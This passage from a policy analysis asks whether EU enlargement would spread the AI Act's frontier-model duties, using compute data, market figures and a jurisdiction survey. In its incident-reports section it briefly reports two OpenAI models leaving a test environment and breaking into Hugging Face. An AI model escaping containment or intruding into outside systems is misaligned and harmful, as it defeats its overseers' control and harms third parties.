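| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI | 4 |
| France | Mistral AI | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |
| The ten applicants | None | 0 |
| Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | None | 0 |

The list dates from about mid-2025, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on it. Newer data show a similar pattern. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK. Its chart covers only selected places, so a Turkish or Norwegian model could be missing. In August 2026 the writer Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's data, found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute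 of frontier models.

Counting models by training compute can miss some that would face these duties, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, an American protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations. A specialised biology model from Türkiye or Norway could qualify in the same way.

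The count may also not stay at zero, because a Turkish bank or a Norwegian oil company could now afford to train a model that reaches the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates that training it took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, a model at the threshold would cost roughly $10 million.

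Such a model would be far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, was trained with 46 times the threshold amount of compute. Epoch AI has warned that regulators who rely on compute thresholds will have to oversee many models or keep raising the thresholds. If an applicant state produces a systemic-risk model by 2030, the model will probably qualify only because the threshold is out of date.

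### The Act already binds nearly all of them

A Turkish developer with customers in Germany would already have to meet the duties in Article 55, because the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission, and the AI Office has held technical talks with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

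Accession would therefore bring new duties only to developers that sell in an applicant state but not in the EU. Suppose a developer has decided that 450 million EU consumers aren't worth the cost of compliance, but still sells in Serbia. When Serbia joins, the developer has to comply with EU rules or leave. It would almost certainly leave such a small market. That would protect Serbians from its model, but the developer wouldn't test the model any more carefully.

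A provider can also be bound by a rule without complying with it. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training content, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* could find only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The AI Office could close that gap now, and enlargement would not help it do so.

### Add up the market

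In 2024, the EU had about 450 million people and an annual output of about €18 trillion. Ukraine's population is uncertain because of the war, so its row is approximate.

| Group | People | Share of EU | Output | Share of EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro, Albania | 3 million | 0.7% | €32 billion | 0.2% |
| Ukraine, Moldova | 37 million | 8% | €195 billion | 1.1% |
| Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia, Kosovo, Georgia | 17 million | 4% | €165 billion | 0.9% |
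| Türkiye | 86 million | 19% | €1,250 billion | 7% |
| Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | 6 million | 1.3% | €485 billion | 2.7% |

Economic output is a better guide than population to what a developer would lose by leaving a market, because companies and consumers in richer countries spend more on AI. The nine applicants other than Türkiye, whose accession talks have stalled, would add 13 per cent to the EU's population but only about 2 per cent to its output. The three EEA states outside the EU have a ninth as many people as those nine applicants but a larger output.

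A developer that earns €5 billion a year in the EU would earn about €110 million a year in the nine applicant countries if its sales were proportional to economic output. That is too little to change its decision about whether to sell in the EU. Enlargement also wouldn't raise the maximum fine, because the Act sets it as a share of worldwide turnover, which already includes sales in those countries.

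### Who would supervise

Until accession, no authority in an applicant state can do the AI Office's job. The Office takes over on the day the country joins. If it then ordered a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU, the order would also cover the new member.

The clearest gain is that the Office's orders would protect about 507 million people instead of 450 million if the nine applicants joined. The Office would have to do this with its current staff, and Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's judgement that it has too few resources for its mandate.

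The steps give a low estimate. If all ten applicants and the three EEA states adopted Article 55 tomorrow, it would bind no known developer that it doesn't already bind. By 2030 it might newly bind one or two, most likely with models behind the frontier, and they would probably sell in the EU anyway. Spreading the rules through these agreements protects more people but does very little to change how developers build models.

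### What twenty jurisdictions did without an accession duty

Governments might still have copied the model duties for their own reasons. The best evidence on this is the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues. They chose 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies sell and use the models: the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. France was eligible despite hosting Mistral because they set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations.

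Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, leaving out defence and national security. They used an AI model to find and code many of the provisions and checked each one against the source. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each country. The researchers collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, with 382 provisions in four areas. They also recorded 205 cases where they had searched and found nothing, so that these would not be confused with cases they had not searched.

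Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18. Few of the rest affect developers:

- **Risk assessment.** Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority.
- **Evaluation.** There are 136 provisions, and six are binding. Two of the six reach the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea.
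- **Prohibitions.** Of 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use of AI and 24 target something a system is able to do.
- **Incident reporting.** Only the EU has a binding duty on providers to report serious incidents.

The survey's headline finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act is a possible exception. As usually translated, it requires companies only to make an effort to have high-impact AI verified or certified beforehand, which may be why the headline finding leaves it out. At most, then, one of the 17 jurisdictions outside the EU adopted such a duty without having to.

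The sample includes no EU applicants and no EEA states outside the EU, so it can't test accession directly, but it can show whether a looser tie makes a difference. Schwab and colleagues did not code ties to the EU, but four of the 17 have ties that resemble association. Chile and Israel have association agreements with the EU, the UK's trade agreement counts as one under EU law, and Switzerland has many treaties with the EU.

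| Group | Jurisdictions | With any binding provision | Binding provisions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, France, Germany | 3 | 1 (EU law, which binds all three) | 26 | – |
| Chile, Israel, Switzerland, UK | 4 | 1 | 12 | 3.0 |
| The other thirteen | 13 | 9, counting a Dubai free zone | 47 | 3.6 |

The associated group does no better than the rest. All 12 of its binding provisions come from British laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on a model provider. The group has only four countries, so the averages mean little, and Brazil alone accounts for 18 of the 47 in the last row. None of the four has an annex of EU laws with deadlines like Ukraine's, so the comparison is better evidence about association in name than about association like Ukraine's.

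An expert reviewer attributed Switzerland's lack of rules to its reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU, so the Act can make copying it seem unnecessary to a neighbour. In Chile, the government's revised bill followed the Act closely, but universities, companies and civil society all opposed it at the hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not backed the bill, and no reward from the EU depended on it.

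### Data centres and the refuge argument

One argument that the channel still matters is that frontier models may soon run, or train, in states outside the EU that are close to it. Norway has cheap power and a large data centre project, Stargate Norway. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus*, from autumn 2025, describes the plan for the British company Nscale to build it and for OpenAI and the Norwegian group Aker to own it. The project was ten times the size of the one OpenAI had announced for Britain.

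The AI Act's model duties fall on the provider that places the model on the EU market, wherever the chips are. Hosting a data centre doesn't make Norway or its companies a provider. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that compute thresholds in the EU and the United States count the operations used in training and attach no duty to inference, the computing a model does when it answers. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer during inference, so a site like the Norwegian one could run very capable models without triggering any new duty.

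Location does matter for security, because Article 55 requires the provider to protect the model's physical infrastructure, and an inspector needs legal power in the country where the building stands. The AI Office's power to inspect premises covers the EU, so Norway would need the Joint Committee to give it, or ESA, a matching power. That would improve frontier safety, and it would be a better use of the drafters' time than fines for Norwegian frontier developers, since there are none.

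Extending the Act through accession and association agreements would do little to stop developers from escaping it by settling just outside the EU. The Act already covers a developer that moves to Serbia and sells in France. Moving out of the Act's reach is possible only for a developer that gives up the EU market, and that developer could just as well go to the United Arab Emirates or stay in the United States. Closing ten of well over a hundred possible refuges would hardly limit its options.

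Norway offers a small test, since its companies could see the Act coming. Computer Weekly named four that had left or were leaving:

- Gelato was moving to Sweden, where the AI Act already applied, because of Norwegian taxes.
- The robotics company 1X blamed tax laws for its move to Silicon Valley.
- Cognite went to the United States for faster growth, away from Europe's regulated market.
- Consigli moved to the UK for a more open business culture.

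Abelia, a Norwegian trade association, said several young companies were looking at the UK because of its lighter regulation and better access to capital. So regulation plays some part, but none of the four trains frontier models and none moved to an applicant state. Bram Timmermans of the Norwegian School of Economics expected the AI law to make little difference because Norway has few companies that develop core technology.

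### Incident reports, bans, officials and votes

A small country could help most with **incident reports**. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If OpenAI did not tell Brussels before the news became public, it is unlikely to give a ministry in Chișinău advance notice.

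A country can collect incident reports from its own hospitals, banks and users without any power over the developer. Schwab and colleagues describe Iradukunda's proposal, made with African governments in mind, for a national database that sorts incidents by the Code of Practice's categories of harm. The country would share these reports with the AI Office, which can demand that a developer change or withdraw a model. An applicant could set up such a database before joining, and it would cost far less than a team of model evaluators, but there is little sign yet that any applicant plans to do so.

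**Prohibited uses** spread more easily than model duties, and the EU's newest bans put some pressure on developers. Schwab and colleagues note that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training. A ban on systems without reasonable safeguards therefore pushes the developer to add them. But prohibitions rarely cover the gravest risks. Of the 127 in the survey, only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability.

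**Trained officials** would be valuable for the national parts of the Act. According to 高, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office was their single contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. A candidate with staff ready would be ahead of most members. But national officials don't supervise model providers after accession, so they would affect frontier safety through advice on the AI Board or jobs at the AI Office.

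New members could use their votes in the Council to defend or weaken Article 55. Most EU laws need the support of 55 per cent of governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the nine applicants other than Türkiye all joined, they would have nine of 36 votes and about 11 per cent of the population. They would need eight more governments to block a law by number of votes. Nobody knows how they would vote. Some members of Ukraine's parliament already think the Act regulates too much, and accession would give them a say.

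Their votes would count for less on the 10^25 threshold, because the Commission can change it with a delegated act. The governments can stop such an act only if a qualified majority of them objects.

### Leicht's case for working on deployment

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, would regard most of this as a distraction. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he argued that countries without frontier developers cannot steer how American and Chinese companies build models, and that safety advocates in those countries should stop trying.

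First, he thinks rules from abroad will fail once they become too burdensome, because developers will call on the US government and use their own economic weight to get around them. He accepts, though, that the safety chapter of the Code of Practice is a very effective tool for carrying out the Act. He thinks the GDPR succeeded because officials built it up while few politicians were watching, whereas AI now has everyone's attention. He also doubts that the EU's transparency duties add much to California's.

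Second, he thinks the attempt does harm, because American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and governments at home distrust advisers who want to use national leverage for a global cause. Third, people and money are limited, and he would use them to defend against misuse, support workers who lose income to foreign AI companies, and promote international stability.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) reaches a related conclusion, that the race middle powers can win is the adoption of frontier AI in government and the economy. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that such countries cannot avert an AI cyber crisis by regulating in advance, and recommends that they coordinate with each other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that governments should control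 the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development. It notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. That supports Leicht's view of where the power lies, because users in Oslo and Tirana lost access through a decision in Washington.

The first reply is that the EU has begun to enforce. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern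 mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

This weakens Leicht's argument but doesn't refute it, because he predicted trouble when enforcement becomes burdensome, and a request for documents is the mildest thing the Office can do. His prediction will be tested when the Office orders a large American developer to change or withdraw a model it wants to keep selling.

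Schwab and colleagues instead reply that these governments have already done what Leicht recommends. Most of the measures they have adopted concern how people buy and use AI, and only the EU and South Korea tie a duty to a property of the model itself. The survey therefore can't show that regulating developers from abroad would fail, because hardly anyone outside the EU has tried it.

This dispute matters less for applicants than it seems. Leicht objects to spending political capital on rules for foreign developers, but applicants spend none because Article 55 will apply to them when they join. Until then, his advice and the SHARE Foundation's lead to much the same plan of leaving the model duties to Brussels and putting scarce staff to work on how hospitals, police and companies use AI. Leicht and the EU's defenders disagree about whether Brussels should keep enforcing Article 55, but that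 is a question for current members.

In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht went further and argued that middle powers should jointly build their own frontier models. If Norway, Türkiye or Ukraine took part in such a project, that country would for the first time have a developer that Article 55 could bind.

### If the EU weakens its own rules

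An applicant would inherit any weakening of EU law before it joins. The EU could weaken the frontier duties by repealing them, raising the threshold, or leaving the text unchanged but not enforcing it.

Raising the threshold would be the easiest change. Epoch gives a numerical estimate of training compute for 25 of its 33 models. At 10^26 operations, the threshold South Korea and California use, only two of the 25 would remain, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3. Mistral, Aramco and all the Chinese developers would drop out, based on their models in mid-2025. Newer models are larger, so the effect today would be smaller, but the change would still exempt the kind of second-tier developer that an applicant state might one day have.

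A national copy would not protect an applicant against this. The country's version of Article 55 would stay in force until it joined the EU, but it would have no developer at home to apply the rules to and little power over those abroad. On joining, the country would have to repeal its copy. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein would keep an older, stricter text only until the Joint Committee added the amendment, which could take a year or two.

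So far the EU has weakened other parts of the Act, postponing the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus but leaving the duties in Article 55 unchanged. If that pattern continued, applicants would adopt lighter rules for hiring tools and credit scoring but the same duties for frontier developers, almost none of whom are within their reach. If the EU weakened Article 55 instead, the applicants' own laws would hardly be affected, but the change would matter far more to the world because everyone who relies on the tests that American developers now run for the EU would lose out.
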